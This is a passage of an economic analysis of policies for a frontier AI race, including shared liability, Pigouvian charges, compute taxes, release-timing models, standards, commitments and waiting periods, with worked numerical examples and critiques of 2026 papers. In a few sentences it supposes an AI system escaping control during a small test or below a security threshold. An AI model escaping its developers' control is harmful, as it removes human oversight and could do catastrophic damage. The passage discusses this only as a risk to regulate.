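If an AI company causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, Friedman would make the other frontier companies pay the rest, an arrangement called shared residual liability. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula would estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The idea comes from US state guaranty associations, which cover claims when an insurance company becomes insolvent.

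Shared residual liability would give victims more, but its effect on precaution is less direct. In the two-firm example, a firm with assets of 250 that owes 300 to outsiders and 300 to its rival might pay each of them 125. The rival would then cover the outsiders' remaining 175. The firm that caused the disaster would still pay 250, so it would still choose a precaution level of 0.35.

Shared liability changes how careful the firms would like each other to be. Under a binding agreement, they would choose a care level of 0.725 without shared liability and 0.90, the social optimum, with it, because shared liability makes them jointly bear all the harm. This gives them a common interest in preventing harm to outsiders, which a safety agreement alone doesn't. Shared liability doesn't make the agreement easier to keep, since δ^T still has to be at least 0.5 in the repeated game, and the firms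 therefore still need to detect breaches quickly.

Friedman expects shared liability to make rivals monitor one another. They might agree on outside audits, share tools for keeping AI systems under control, or set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest US law firms have done. AI companies know the technology better than officials do and can react faster. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to protect such cooperation.

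But monitoring has its own free-rider problem. With five equally risky companies, the four that didn't cause a disaster would each pay a quarter of the excess. A company that spent money on restraining a reckless rival would therefore get only a quarter of the saving, and the other three would get the rest for nothing. The problem is milder in an industry with so few leading companies than in most others. But a company also needs to be able to inspect its rival's work and influence what the rival does, and shared liability provides neither ability. The suggested formula doesn't help much, because computing power and revenue measure a company's size better than its care, so a company that cut back its safety testing might owe no more than before.

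Companies might also free-ride by taking risks at their rivals' expense. Friedman's main safeguard is that rivals pay nothing until the responsible company has paid all it can, which keeps its precaution at 0.35 in the example. If rivals started paying after the company had paid only 100, it would choose 0.20. Friedman still sees a case for rivals paying early to save a company close to a major safety breakthrough, though any company in trouble would be tempted to claim it was close to one. Requiring the company to repay its rivals later would restore some of the deterrent, if it survived long enough to do so.

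The rivals may also be short of money when payment is due. According to AI Frontiers, a severe AI disaster would probably cause AI companies' share prices to fall sharply, making it harder for all of them to raise funds. Courts may be unable to make foreign developers pay. Governments sometimes act as insurers of last resort for nuclear accidents, but Tran questions whether taxpayers should underwrite private AI risks in the same way. If the state promised to pay the excess, the companies would also lose their reason to monitor one another.

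## Charges on risky training and on computing power

Damages come too late if a disaster bankrupts the responsible firm or leaves no court to award them. A Pigouvian charge avoids this problem because the government collects it before anyone knows whether a disaster will happen.

In the two-firm example, suppose each firm must pay 60 × (1 − s) to take part in the race. A firm that takes no precaution pays 60, and a firm that takes full precaution pays nothing. The rate equals the expected harm to others from a firm that takes no precaution, which is a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 600. An extra hundredth of precaution now saves the firm 0.3 in expected losses of its own and 0.6 in charges, and costs it 0.2 in prize money. The firm stops where the effort costs 0.7:

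s = (30 + 60 − 20)/100 = 0.70.

Strict liability for the full 600 gives the same result, and the firm pays the same amount on average. But under liability the firm must pay all 600 at once, and a firm that would have only 250 left after a disaster chooses 0.35. The charge is never more than 60, so the same firm can pay it and chooses 0.70.

The contest effect again keeps precaution below 0.90. Restoring the social optimum requires a charge of 80. The extra 20 cancels the prize money a firm can expect to take from its rival by dropping all precaution. It stays at 20 however rare disasters are, whereas the equivalent surcharge on damages rises from 200 to 2,000 if q falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

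| Charge per unit of missing precaution | Precaution | Each firm pays | Each firm's payoff after the charge | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | −4.5 | 64 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 20 | −12 | 9 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 18 | −10.5 | 4 |
| 80 | 0.90 | 8 | −4.5 | 0 |

The firms would prefer a charge of 80 to a charge of 60, because at the higher rate both take so much precaution that they pay less. They end up exactly as well off as in the original race. If the government gave each firm what its rival paid, each would earn 3.5 and still choose 0.90, since a firm can't influence its rival's payment.

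A charge can also work alongside liability. If a firm can pay damages of 250, those damages already deter it as much as a charge of 25 would, so the charge can fall from 80 to 55.

The main weakness of a charge is that the regulator has to estimate the risk in advance. A court awards damages for harm that has already happened, but the charge depends on q, which nobody can observe. If the regulator thinks q is 0.05 when the true value is 0.10, it sets the charge at 50 (30 for harm to others plus 20 for the contest), and precaution is 0.60. If it instead thinks q is 0.20, it sets the charge at 140 and both firms choose full precaution, for a welfare loss of only 1. The welfare loss from overestimating the danger is this small only because speed has no social value in the example.

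### What to tax

A charge on missing precaution works only if an inspector can measure precaution. The nearest practical equivalent is a charge on measured risk, in which evaluators estimate the danger of a planned training run and the developer pays in proportion. This charge rewards any precaution that lowers the estimate. But researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence about Anthropic's research, and a developer with money at stake would have reason to hide evidence of danger.

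A flat fee for each large training run is easier to collect, but it doesn't depend on how careful the firm is. In the two-firm example, precaution stays at 0.10 until the fee is high enough to drive a firm out. A firm loses 4.5 by racing and 21 by quitting, so it will pay up to 16.5 to stay in. If the fee is higher than that, one firm leaves. The other, now without a rival, raises its precaution to 0.30, and the expected number of disasters falls from 0.18 to 0.07.

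Computing power is the most measurable proxy for danger, since training a leading model takes a great deal of it. But companies also use the same chips for other work. In Gan's model of the White House accord, when the firms race, they use half of their computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. A uniform tax on computing power would fall on all three uses. It would also charge a developer less for a dangerous system if the developer had trained it efficiently.

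A tax on computing power would be better targeted if it exempted safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) examines where extra computing power for safety should come from. In his main case, a rule that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the risk of disaster from 75 to 51 per cent. This result is within one percentage point of that from the best rule he tests that also cuts capability research. However, Gan's regulator dictates how firms divide their computing power, whereas a tax would have to induce them to change the division themselves. An exemption would also encourage firms to label capability research as safety work.

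A government could also base a tax on the release date, as in a model by Qi, or cap risk instead of charging for it. Gan cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a monthly cap on risk, which would require the same kind of estimate as a charge on risk.

### When taxing resources backfires

A tax on computing power may also leave firms with less to spend on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine this possibility in a May 2026 working paper. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk that AGI proves catastrophic once it arrives depends on the number of firms. More resources reduce that risk when the number of firms is below a critical level, and increase it above that level, where firms race at an expected loss. A tax on resources therefore increases the risk when there are few firms.

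A simple example of a race, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. It is not the paper's model but has the same features. Each firm spends a share a of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. A larger share brings AGI sooner on average, but a is also the probability that the firm's AGI causes a disaster. The first firm to reach AGI earns 100 if the AGI is safe, and every firm loses 100 if it isn't. Firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year. A firm that spent everything on speed would take an average of ten years to reach AGI with a small budget and one year with a large budget.

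Each firm then does best by choosing

a = (100 − W)/400,

where W is what it expects to earn from the race as a whole. A firm with good prospects has more to lose from a careless finish, so it spends less on speed.

| Number of firms | Risk of disaster, small budgets | Risk of disaster, large budgets | Each firm's expected payoff, large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% | 42 |
| 2 | 24% | 21% | 15 |
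| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | 28% | −13 |
| 10 | 29% | 31% | −23 |

Larger budgets make AGI arrive sooner. With one or two firms, the race has an expected gain, so earlier arrival raises W and makes firms more careful. With more than three firms, the race has an expected loss, so earlier arrival lowers W and makes firms more reckless. A tax that reduced large budgets to small ones would delay AGI in either case, but it would raise the risk from 21 to 24 per cent with two firms and lower it from 28 to 27 per cent with five.

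The critical number in this race is 2 plus the ratio of the prize to each firm's loss in a disaster. It is three here because the prize equals the loss, and it would be twelve if the prize were ten times the loss. A regulator would therefore need to know how firms weigh victory against disaster to tell whether a tax on their resources would help.

The five firms with large budgets keep racing at an expected loss of 13 because, as in the two-firm example, quitting is worse. A firm that left would expect to lose 25.

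This result applies to taxes on all of a firm's spending. In the numerical race, a charge on speed alone pushes firms towards safety however many firms there are, because it makes speed more expensive relative to safety. However, spending on speed is hard to separate from spending on safety.

Dziuda told UChicago Harris that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources". She suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. Such consolidation can lower the risk in her model. In the numerical race, if the five firms with large budgets merged into two and kept all their resources, the risk would fall from 28 to 21 per cent. Neither her model nor the numerical race includes what customers might lose to higher prices.

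Polborn (2025), one of Dziuda's co-authors, reaches a different conclusion about mergers in an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that paper's model, the chance of disaster depends only on the least restrained system that anyone builds. One developer is still safer than two, but two rivals are usually more reckless than a larger group.

Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a disaster, and a player's chance of winning is proportional to how far it loosens its restrictions. By Polborn's formula, two players each have a reason to keep loosening until loosening by another 1 per cent would cut everyone's chance of survival by 0.024 per cent. With ten players, each stops when the cut would be 0.009 per cent, because loosening slightly more rarely changes who wins when there are many rivals. Merging ten firms into two could therefore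 increase the danger if the danger comes from the most reckless system, but reduce it if the danger comes from whichever system arrives first.

A less drastic remedy is for a firm to commit to a slower and safer course, which UChicago Harris reports can sometimes benefit the firm itself. In the numerical race with two firms and large budgets, each spends about 21 per cent on speed. If one could bind itself to 18 per cent, the other would cut its share to 20 per cent. The first firm's expected payoff would rise from 14.6 to 15.2, and its rival's to 18.3. The first firm's gain is small and depends on the rival believing the commitment, because the first firm would be tempted to speed up again afterwards.

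Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a case for a public developer that puts safety before speed. It might reach AGI first and more safely, and encourage private firms to be more careful. It would need a large budget to make much difference. If a public developer with a private firm's budget joined the five-firm race and spent only 5 per cent of it on speed, the risk would fall only from 28 to 27 per cent, because the public developer would seldom win. With ten times that budget, it would lower the risk to 22 per cent.

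### When developers and regulators disagree about risk

Even when a charge is based on the regulator's estimate of the risk, its result depends on the developer's own opinion. Part of the harm falls on the developer, and how much this deters it depends on how likely it thinks a disaster is. Suppose a firm in the two-firm example believes that q is 0.05 when it is really 0.10. The charge of 80 then gives precaution of (15 + 80 − 20)/100 = 0.75, and the regulator would have to charge 95 to restore it to 0.90. The effect of liability depends even more on the firm's opinion, because the firm also underestimates the damages it will owe. Full damages of 600 would raise its precaution only to 0.25, compared with 0.70 if it judged the risk correctly.

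Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this kind of disagreement. In their model, a single developer can sell an algorithm for two periods. The algorithm may harm the public in proportion to its number of users, and the developer bears a small part of that harm. The developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator. In the first period, the developer can release the algorithm to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the algorithm is, but does more harm if the algorithm is dangerous.

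If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, a tax equal to the actual harm leads the developer to make every decision as society would want. If they disagree, an optimistic developer expects to pay less than the regulator expects it to, and a developer that sees no danger ignores the tax.

A tax on expected harm, based on the regulator's estimate, depends less on the developer's opinion. To work perfectly, though, it needs two corrections that require the regulator to know what the developer believes. One is for the harm the developer itself would suffer, like the extra 15 in the two-firm example. The other is for what the developer hopes to learn from testing. An optimistic developer overvalues the test because it expects good results, so it makes the test too large. In the formula with α = 1/2, a developer that expects to gain twice as much from the results as the regulator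 expects will test on up to four times as many people as it should. Asking developers what they believe doesn't solve the problem, because they could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that Pigouvian taxes fail, but in their model the taxes fail only in the first period, when developers test their algorithms. No single tax rate leads developers with different beliefs to run tests of the right size. Once the results are in, the regulator can set the tax at zero if the algorithm is worth having and at 100% of revenue if it isn't, and no developer will release a product that earns nothing.

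Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a rule with two stages:

1. If the regulator expects little harm, it allows full release at once. Otherwise it allows a test on a limited number of users.
2. After the test, it uses the results to approve full release or order the developer to withdraw the algorithm.

The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because every developer is optimistic enough to test on as many people as the rule allows. The rule also works if developers can't pay more in tax than they earn from sales. Under that limit, a tax on actual harm in both periods fails, and so does a tax on expected harm in the first period.

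This is a strong result, but it assumes the regulator's beliefs are the correct measure of welfare. If the developer is right to be optimistic, the rule holds back a useful product. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes on actual harm work well when developers know much more than regulators and the two largely agree.

The model also has no rival developer. In a race, the rule would stop firms from releasing a system early, but it wouldn't stop them from rushing to train it. The model assumes that harm grows with the number of users. This fits fraud or misinformation better than loss of control, where a system could escape during a small test and do as much damage as after a full release. If a release can't be reversed, the rule reduces to either allowing or banning the algorithm.

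Developers sometimes limit a release without being told to. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 that was meant to reveal risks before wider deployment.

### A voluntary fee on cooperation

Taxes and licences need a government that can enforce them, and no government has authority over every AI developer. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a charge that developers would pay by choice. An independent matchmaker would pair companies that could gain by sharing computing power, data or discoveries. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Because cooperation also speeds up the race, the fee has to cover the danger each deal adds.

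The scheme builds on the preemption model that Tan (2025) first presented in *The Suicide Region*. A deal raises the combined value of two companies' projects by a fraction k − 1. The companies will use the matchmaker if its fee is smaller than both this gain and the cost of arranging the deal themselves. Kapelko expects a moderate fee to meet both conditions easily for large companies.

A moderate fee may not cover the added danger, however. Kapelko's formula for a fee that does is

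D × λe^(−λτ) × 2(k − 1)/μ,

where D is the loss from ruin, λ is the rate at which safety research makes progress, τ is how long that research lasts before deployment, and μ is the growth rate of the project's value. If each company's project is worth V, their joint gain from a deal is 2(k − 1)V. The factor 2(k − 1) appears in both expressions and cancels, so however productive the cooperation is, the companies will pay the full fee only if

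V > D × λe^(−λτ)/μ.

In Tan's example, D is 100 and the chance of ruin, e^(−λτ), is 20 per cent. If safety research lasts five years, λ is about 0.32. If the project's value grows by 10 per cent a year, V has to exceed 64 before the companies will join, but in Tan's race they deploy as soon as V reaches 12.5, long before the fee is worth paying. Halving the fee would lower the threshold only to 32. If the value grew by 50 per cent a year, the threshold for the full fee would still be about 13.

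A greater danger makes companies less likely to join. If ruin were ten times as harmful, the threshold would be ten times as high, but the companies would still deploy at 12.5. The matchmaker could attract them with a lower fee, but that fee would no longer cover the danger its deals created.

Companies might also meet through the matchmaker and then make later deals without it. Kapelko would exclude any company that did this. Suppose a company makes one deal per period and gains 10 from each before paying its share of the fee, which is 4. Bypassing the matchmaker saves it 4 once, while exclusion costs it 6 in every later period, so it keeps using the matchmaker if its discount factor is above 0.4. This assumes that an excluded company can't cooperate with anyone. Two companies that have already learned to work together might continue without the matchmaker and lose nothing.

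The fees may also pay for research that makes AI more capable as well as safer. Kapelko proves that if too much of the money leaks into capabilities, no number of deals will let safety research catch up. In a stricter version of the model, with any leakage, a large enough increase in deals leaves safety further behind. Kapelko replies that existing safety funding leaks too, so a fund that screened its projects would improve on current practice. But that comparison leaves out the effect of the deals, which bring deployment closer and might never have happened without the matchmaker.

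### AI taxes proposed in 2026

By December 2026, no government appeared to have adopted or proposed a charge tied to the danger of training an AI system. US politicians had proposed many other taxes on AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) groups the options under data centers, chips, data, AI companies and their products, automation, and general tax reform. Its reasons for taxing AI include raising revenue, making data centers pay for the costs they impose on communities, and discouraging layoffs.

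Most of the proposals in Congress aim to share the gains from AI. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process, that would pay for housing, infrastructure, and care for children and the elderly. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) covers other plans, including a tax on the energy that data centers use. A token tax would fall mainly on the use of finished models, so a developer could train a dangerous system and owe little until customers began to use it.

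In August, Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, made the closest proposal to a charge on computing power. He called for an excise tax on data centers and an end to some of their tax breaks (Becker 2026, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*). Such a tax would cost a careful developer as much as a careless one with the same facilities. A tax high enough to limit computing power would also be the kind of restriction that can backfire in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

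In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) include systemic risks from rapid frontier development among the harms that taxes might address. They argue that each tax should match a specific harm and warn that the taxed activity may be hard to measure or may move elsewhere. A developer could avoid a national charge by training its next model abroad, without making the model any safer.

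## Standards, taxes and waiting periods in a model of release dates

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, ranks minimum standards, taxes, voluntary commitments and compulsory waiting periods in a single model, which makes them easier to compare than if each were studied in a different one. Qi ranks a minimum standard first and finds that it can reach the social optimum. In Qi's analysis, a tax closes about half of the welfare gap, and a waiting period leaves society worse off than no rule at all. The paper's equations support ranking the standard above the tax, but not the conclusion about waiting periods.

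### How the race brings release forward

Two identical firms start work on an AI system at the same time, and each chooses when to release its own. After development time t, a system's quality is 1 − e^(−t), which starts at 0 and approaches 1. Releasing the system causes harm equal to (1 − quality)², so early work improves safety most, reducing harm from 1 to 0.14 in the first unit of time and to 0.02 in the second.

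A firm's income is its system's quality times its market share. The first firm to release permanently takes a share α of the market, which Qi sets at 0.7, and the other firm gets 0.3. If they release together, they split the market equally. Firms and society both discount the future at 10 per cent per unit of time, so one unit could be a year.

A firm without a rival would release at 2.40, when further improvement no longer makes up for the delay. The best date for society, once the harm is included, is 2.64. The two dates are close because little harm remains by then, so nearly all of the problem comes from rivalry.

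If a firm expects its rival to release at 2.40, it can raise its share from 50 to 70 per cent by releasing slightly earlier. The rival can do the same, so the planned date keeps getting earlier until leading pays no better than following. Once the leader has released, the follower has no reason to hurry, so it waits until 2.40 and earns 0.21, which is 30 per cent of the system's discounted value of 0.72. The leader gets 70 per cent, so it can earn the same amount from a system worth three sevenths as much, and systems reach that value at 0.38. If time is measured in years, the first release comes after less than five months, whereas a firm without a rival would wait almost two and a half years.

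Even a small first-mover advantage brings the first release forward a long way:

| Share of the first to release | Date of first release |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 |
| 55% | 1.05 |
| 60% | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.08 |

Policies that weaken this advantage could therefore do a lot of good. Riordan (1992), in *Regulation and Preemptive Technology Adoption*, finds that price and entry regulations often have the benefit of slowing adoption, because they make preemption less attractive. But they sometimes change which firm adopts first and speed up adoption by one of the two.

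Qi probably overstates the advantage by fixing the follower's share at 30 per cent however good its system is. At 2.40 the follower's system has a quality of 0.91, against 0.32 for the leader's, so customers might well switch. *Better Late Than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) lets profits depend on the difference in quality. In some cases, one firm enters early with a low-quality product while the other keeps developing and ends up earning more, so neither tries to preempt the other. In the paper's example, this happens when customers differ enough in how much they care about quality.

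### One leader and one follower

Both firms releasing at 0.38, as Qi assumes, isn't an equilibrium, because each would earn 0.15 from half the market but could earn 0.21 by waiting and following. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, analyses the standard two-firm game. One firm moves at the preemption date, and the other follows at its own best date. Each firm is equally likely to move first. In Qi's example, the leader releases at 0.38 and the follower at 2.40, and each earns 0.21.

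In some preemption games, firms can also settle on a late joint release date without outside help, because taking the lead earlier would be worth less to a firm than waiting for that date. This isn't possible in Qi's model, where releasing a moment before any agreed date always raises a firm's share from 50 to 70 per cent.

Correcting the equilibrium halves the welfare loss from having no rule, from 1.29 to about 0.65. Qi measures welfare by adding up half of each system's quality minus its harm, both discounted. When both firms release at 0.38, welfare is −0.59, which is worse than having no AI. With one leader and one follower, it is 0.06, because society gets one poor system and one good one. Both losses are measured from the optimum of 0.71.

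The correction also weakens some of Qi's evidence. Qi predicts that rivals will release at almost the same time, and cites November 2025, when four leading developers released new models within two weeks. The corrected two-firm model instead predicts a long gap. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, show that releases can cluster with three or more firms if being first is worth little more than being second. Competition for second place then pushes releases so early that no firm wants to go earlier still. On that reading, the November releases suggest that the first-mover advantage is small, but Qi's model needs a large one to produce early release dates.

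The next table gives Qi's welfare figures, which assume a joint release, and the figures with a leader and a follower where those differ.

| Rule | First release | Second release | Welfare, according to Qi | Welfare, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 2.40 | −0.59 | 0.06 |
| Waiting period of 0.19, system frozen | 0.57 | 2.59 | −1.14 | 0.06 |
| Tax based on harm | 0.78 | 2.54 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
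| Both firms bound to 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Standard at the optimum | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The standard still does best, followed by binding commitments, then the tax, then no rule. The waiting period, which was clearly worse than no rule, is now almost exactly as good.

### Why the tax leaves the race in place

Qi's tax charges a firm for the harm its system does, which makes releasing a poor system less profitable. It delays the first release from 0.38 to 0.78, only about 18 per cent of the way to the optimal date. Yet this closes 54 per cent of the welfare gap, because harm falls fastest at the start, from 0.46 at 0.38 to 0.21 at 0.78. The corrected figures give the same 54 per cent.

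The tax doesn't remove preemption because the market still splits 70 to 30 between leader and follower. A firm still prefers to lead once the after-tax value of its system reaches three sevenths of what a follower's will be. Making owners pay for the harm from early systems delays that point, but it still comes well before the best release date.

Qi also scales the tax by market share, so the leader pays for only 70 per cent of the harm its system does. If each firm paid for all of it, the first release would move to 0.87 and the tax would close about 62 per cent of the corrected welfare gap. Raising the rate further is a poor way to close the rest, because a tax of about 80 times the harm would hold the leader back until 2.64 but would also make the follower wait until 4.4. A charge on releasing first would work better, like the part of the charge in the two-firm example that cancels the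 contest effect.

### Why a standard can work, and when it can backfire

A standard forbids release until a system reaches a given quality. The optimal standard is a quality of 0.93, which a firm reaches at time 2.64. Both firms release at that time, because they can't release earlier and would lose more from further delay than they would gain from improving the system.

Qi recommends combining a standard with a tax, although the standard alone reaches the optimum in the model. But Qi notes that a standard nobody can specify precisely may only delay release.

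In *Minimum quality standards and novelty requirements in a one-short development race*, Prokop, Régibeau and Rockett (2010) model more varied firms, which differ in research ability and sell different kinds of product. They find that minimum standards raise welfare over a large range of abilities. They favour standards written for a particular industry, because the effects depend on how steeply quality improves there.

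A lax standard can lower welfare, however. Qi's claim that any standard between the market outcome and the optimum improves welfare fails once the equilibrium is corrected. Suppose the standard takes between 0.61 and 0.74 units of time to meet. A firm then earns more from half the market than from releasing second, so both firms release as soon as they meet the standard. Society gets two poor systems instead of one poor and one good, and welfare is lower than with no standard.

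An overly strict standard does much less harm in this example. If it kept both firms from releasing until time 5, nearly twice the optimal time, welfare would still be 0.60. The harm would be greater if people lost more by waiting for AI than a discount rate of 10 per cent implies.

### Binding commitments

Firms could also promise not to release before a certain date. Qi finds that they will ignore such promises if nothing enforces them, and that credible promises can lead to a better outcome than the race. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes a similar contrast in earlier models. Firms that commit to dates in advance adopt at different times, and the first earns more. If they can't commit, they try to adopt before each other, which pushes the first adoption earlier until adopting first earns no more than adopting later.

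Suppose each firm can bind itself to wait until 2.40. Its earnings are then:

| | Rival is bound | Rival is free |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is bound | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Firm is free | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Both firms do better if both are bound. But a firm whose rival is bound prefers to stay unbound and release just before 2.40, so the joint commitment that Qi describes as an equilibrium would not last. A pledge that takes effect only when both firms sign, like the windfall clause, would solve this problem.

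If only one firm binds itself to restraint, it loses nothing in this model, since it would have earned 0.21 anyway. Its rival no longer fears preemption and waits until almost 2.40, which brings welfare to 0.70. Qi treats Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its pause commitment as confirmation of the model, and quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone". In the model, however, truly binding restraint by one of two firms would help society nearly as much as the optimal standard.

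This result favours unilateral restraint much more than Gan's does, but it depends on generous assumptions. The restrained firm keeps 30 per cent of the market however late it arrives, and it has only one rival. With three firms, the two unrestrained ones would keep racing each other. Anthropic could also revise its policy, so rivals had less reason to rely on it than on a promise the company couldn't withdraw.

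Penalties could make a promise credible. A firm gains 0.14 by releasing just before a rival that keeps its promise, so a penalty above that amount is enough if it is certain to be imposed. Repeated races could also make promises credible, if each new generation of AI systems is a separate race and a breach ends cooperation for good. The firms then keep their promises if the discount factor from one generation to the next is at least 0.5. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the first-mover advantage, because a larger advantage increases both the gain from a breach and the loss from the race that follows, and the two effects cancel exactly. Qi instead expects a larger advantage to make cooperation harder, because it increases the gain from cheating.

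### Waiting periods

Under Qi's waiting rule, a firm announces that its system is finished and must then wait a fixed time before releasing it. During the wait, officials review the system and the firm can't change it. Qi compares this to drug approval, where a company can't reformulate a drug under review.

Qi argues that a waiting period meant to give people time to make AI safer would take that time away from development, because firms would still release at time 0.38. With a wait of 0.19, they would freeze their systems at time 0.19, when quality is 0.17 instead of 0.32. The harm from each release would rise from 0.46 to 0.68.

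But the model does not fix the release date at 0.38. A wait delays the leader's and the follower's income equally and lowers the value of both by about 2 per cent. Leading therefore becomes as attractive as following at the same stage of development as before. The leader freezes its system at 0.38 and releases it at 0.57, with the same quality as without the rule. Qi's proof derives the condition that leading and following are equally attractive, which puts the announcement at 0.38, but then subtracts the waiting time from that date.

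Qi's conclusion would follow if an outside deadline, such as the award of a large contract, fixed the release date. Every week of review with the system frozen would then replace a week of development. Freezing is also a drawback when progress is uncertain, because a firm can't act on anything it learns during the review. Under a standard, a firm that has a setback keeps working until its system passes.

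For a waiting period to backfire, Qi says, the regulator must freeze the system during the wait, competition must be intense, and the benefits of being first must come with the announcement instead of the release. Qi expects a wait to improve quality if firms can keep developing during it. In the model, however, they would announce earlier, since an announcement would no longer stop their work. With a wait of 0.19, they would announce at 0.19 and release at 0.38, the same release date as without the rule. Only a wait longer than 0.38 would delay the first release, by acting as a minimum development time.

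The value of a waiting period depends on what people do with it. Reviewers might use it to find and reject dangerous systems, as Qi acknowledges, and others might use it to prepare. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (August 2026) models AI that helps both attackers and defenders, with a window before attackers get access. Defenders can repair weaknesses during the window, but the prospect of repairs makes attackers hurry once they get access. A longer window makes strong liability more useful but delays the benefits of wider access.

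### Prices against quantities

Qi's argument for a standard is based on rivalry between firms, and it would hold even if the regulator knew everything. Weitzman's separate argument, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), depends on what the regulator doesn't know. He compares setting a price, such as a tax on harm, which lets firms decide how much to do, with setting the quantity directly, as a standard does. If the regulator has full knowledge and there is only one producer, either can achieve the same result.

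The regulator may have to set the rule before it learns how costly precaution is. If the cost turns out to be higher than expected, firms that pay a charge take less precaution, while firms under a standard take the same amount. Some reduction is desirable because precaution is more expensive. The charge produces the right reduction if each further cut in precaution does the same additional harm. If the additional harm rises steeply, precaution should hardly fall at all, and the standard comes closer to the right level.

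Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately

σ²(c − b)/(2c²),

where σ² is the variance of the cost of an extra unit of precaution, c is how fast that cost rises as precaution increases, and b is how fast the benefit of extra precaution falls. The price is better if c is larger than b, and the quantity is better if b is larger.

The two-firm example can show both cases. Suppose each extra hundredth of precaution costs 0.1 more or 0.1 less than the regulator expects, with equal probability. The regulator chooses either the charge of 80 or a standard of 0.90, both of which are optimal at the expected cost. In the original example, b is zero because each hundredth of precaution always prevents the same expected harm. For the steep case, suppose the value to outsiders of an extra hundredth rises by 0.03 for every hundredth a firm falls below 0.90, which makes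 b three times c.

| Harm to outsiders | Best precaution, high or low cost | Welfare loss with the charge | Welfare loss with the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0.80 or 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Rises steeply | 0.875 or 0.925 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

With the charge, precaution moves between 0.80 and 1.00 in both cases, which is far too much when harm rises steeply.

Uncertainty about harm has less effect on the choice between a standard and a charge. In Weitzman's model, firms bear none of the harm, so they don't respond when it differs from the regulator's estimate, and both instruments err equally. The exception is when the costs and benefits of precaution rise together. A charge then lets firms cut back on precaution when it is most valuable, so a standard is better. This could easily happen with AI, since a system with unfamiliar abilities may be both harder to test and more dangerous.

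However, AI companies would bear part of the harm themselves and may know more about it than the regulator, which favours a charge. In the two-firm example, a regulator that mistakenly estimates q at 0.05 instead of 0.10 would set a standard of 0.45, reducing welfare by about 20. A charge based on the same mistake would reduce welfare by only 9, because the firms also want to avoid their own losses.

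The case for a standard is strongest where there is a threshold, such as a level of security below which an AI system can escape. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to provide them may cost more than offering a price, but a price that attracts too few planes would be disastrous. He also suspects that prices can go disastrously wrong more often than quantities. That gives a cautious regulator some reason to prefer a standard when it doesn't know how steeply harm rises, which nobody has measured for advanced AI.

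Prices have an advantage when many producers have independent costs, because those with lower costs do more and the others do less. The advantage is probably small among a few AI developers that use similar methods. Weitzman also notes that a price is hard to apply when inspectors can run a pass-or-fail test but can't measure the result on a continuous scale. This may be true of AI evaluators, since checking whether a system passes a fixed set of tests is easier than estimating the harm it will do.

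## How racing firms respond to required precautions

A minimum standard works best when firms obey it and change nothing else. In the two-firm example, a perfectly enforced minimum of 0.90 restores the social optimum. Each firm would like to take less precaution, so both choose exactly 0.90, and each earns 3.5 instead of −4.5 in the race.

Firms may therefore ask for such a rule. A firm that raised its precaution to 0.90 alone, with its rival still at 0.10, would win only 34 per cent of the time and lose 36.5. The same precaution benefits the firm once its rival has to match it. Both firms would even prefer a minimum of 1 to the race, since each would then break even. Consistent with this pattern, OpenAI urged Congress in September 2026 to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

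A firm can sincerely campaign for a binding rule while also campaigning for it to be weak. The firms would prefer a minimum at the joint-profit level of 0.60. Compared with a minimum of 0.90, this leaves each firm 4.5 better off and outsiders 18 worse off.

### Precaution that inspectors can't measure

Suppose precaution has a measured part, such as running a required set of tests, and an unmeasured part, such as following up a worrying result that no test covers. Both parts use the same staff and computing power, and they are equally effective at preventing harm. In the race, the level of each part is 0.05.

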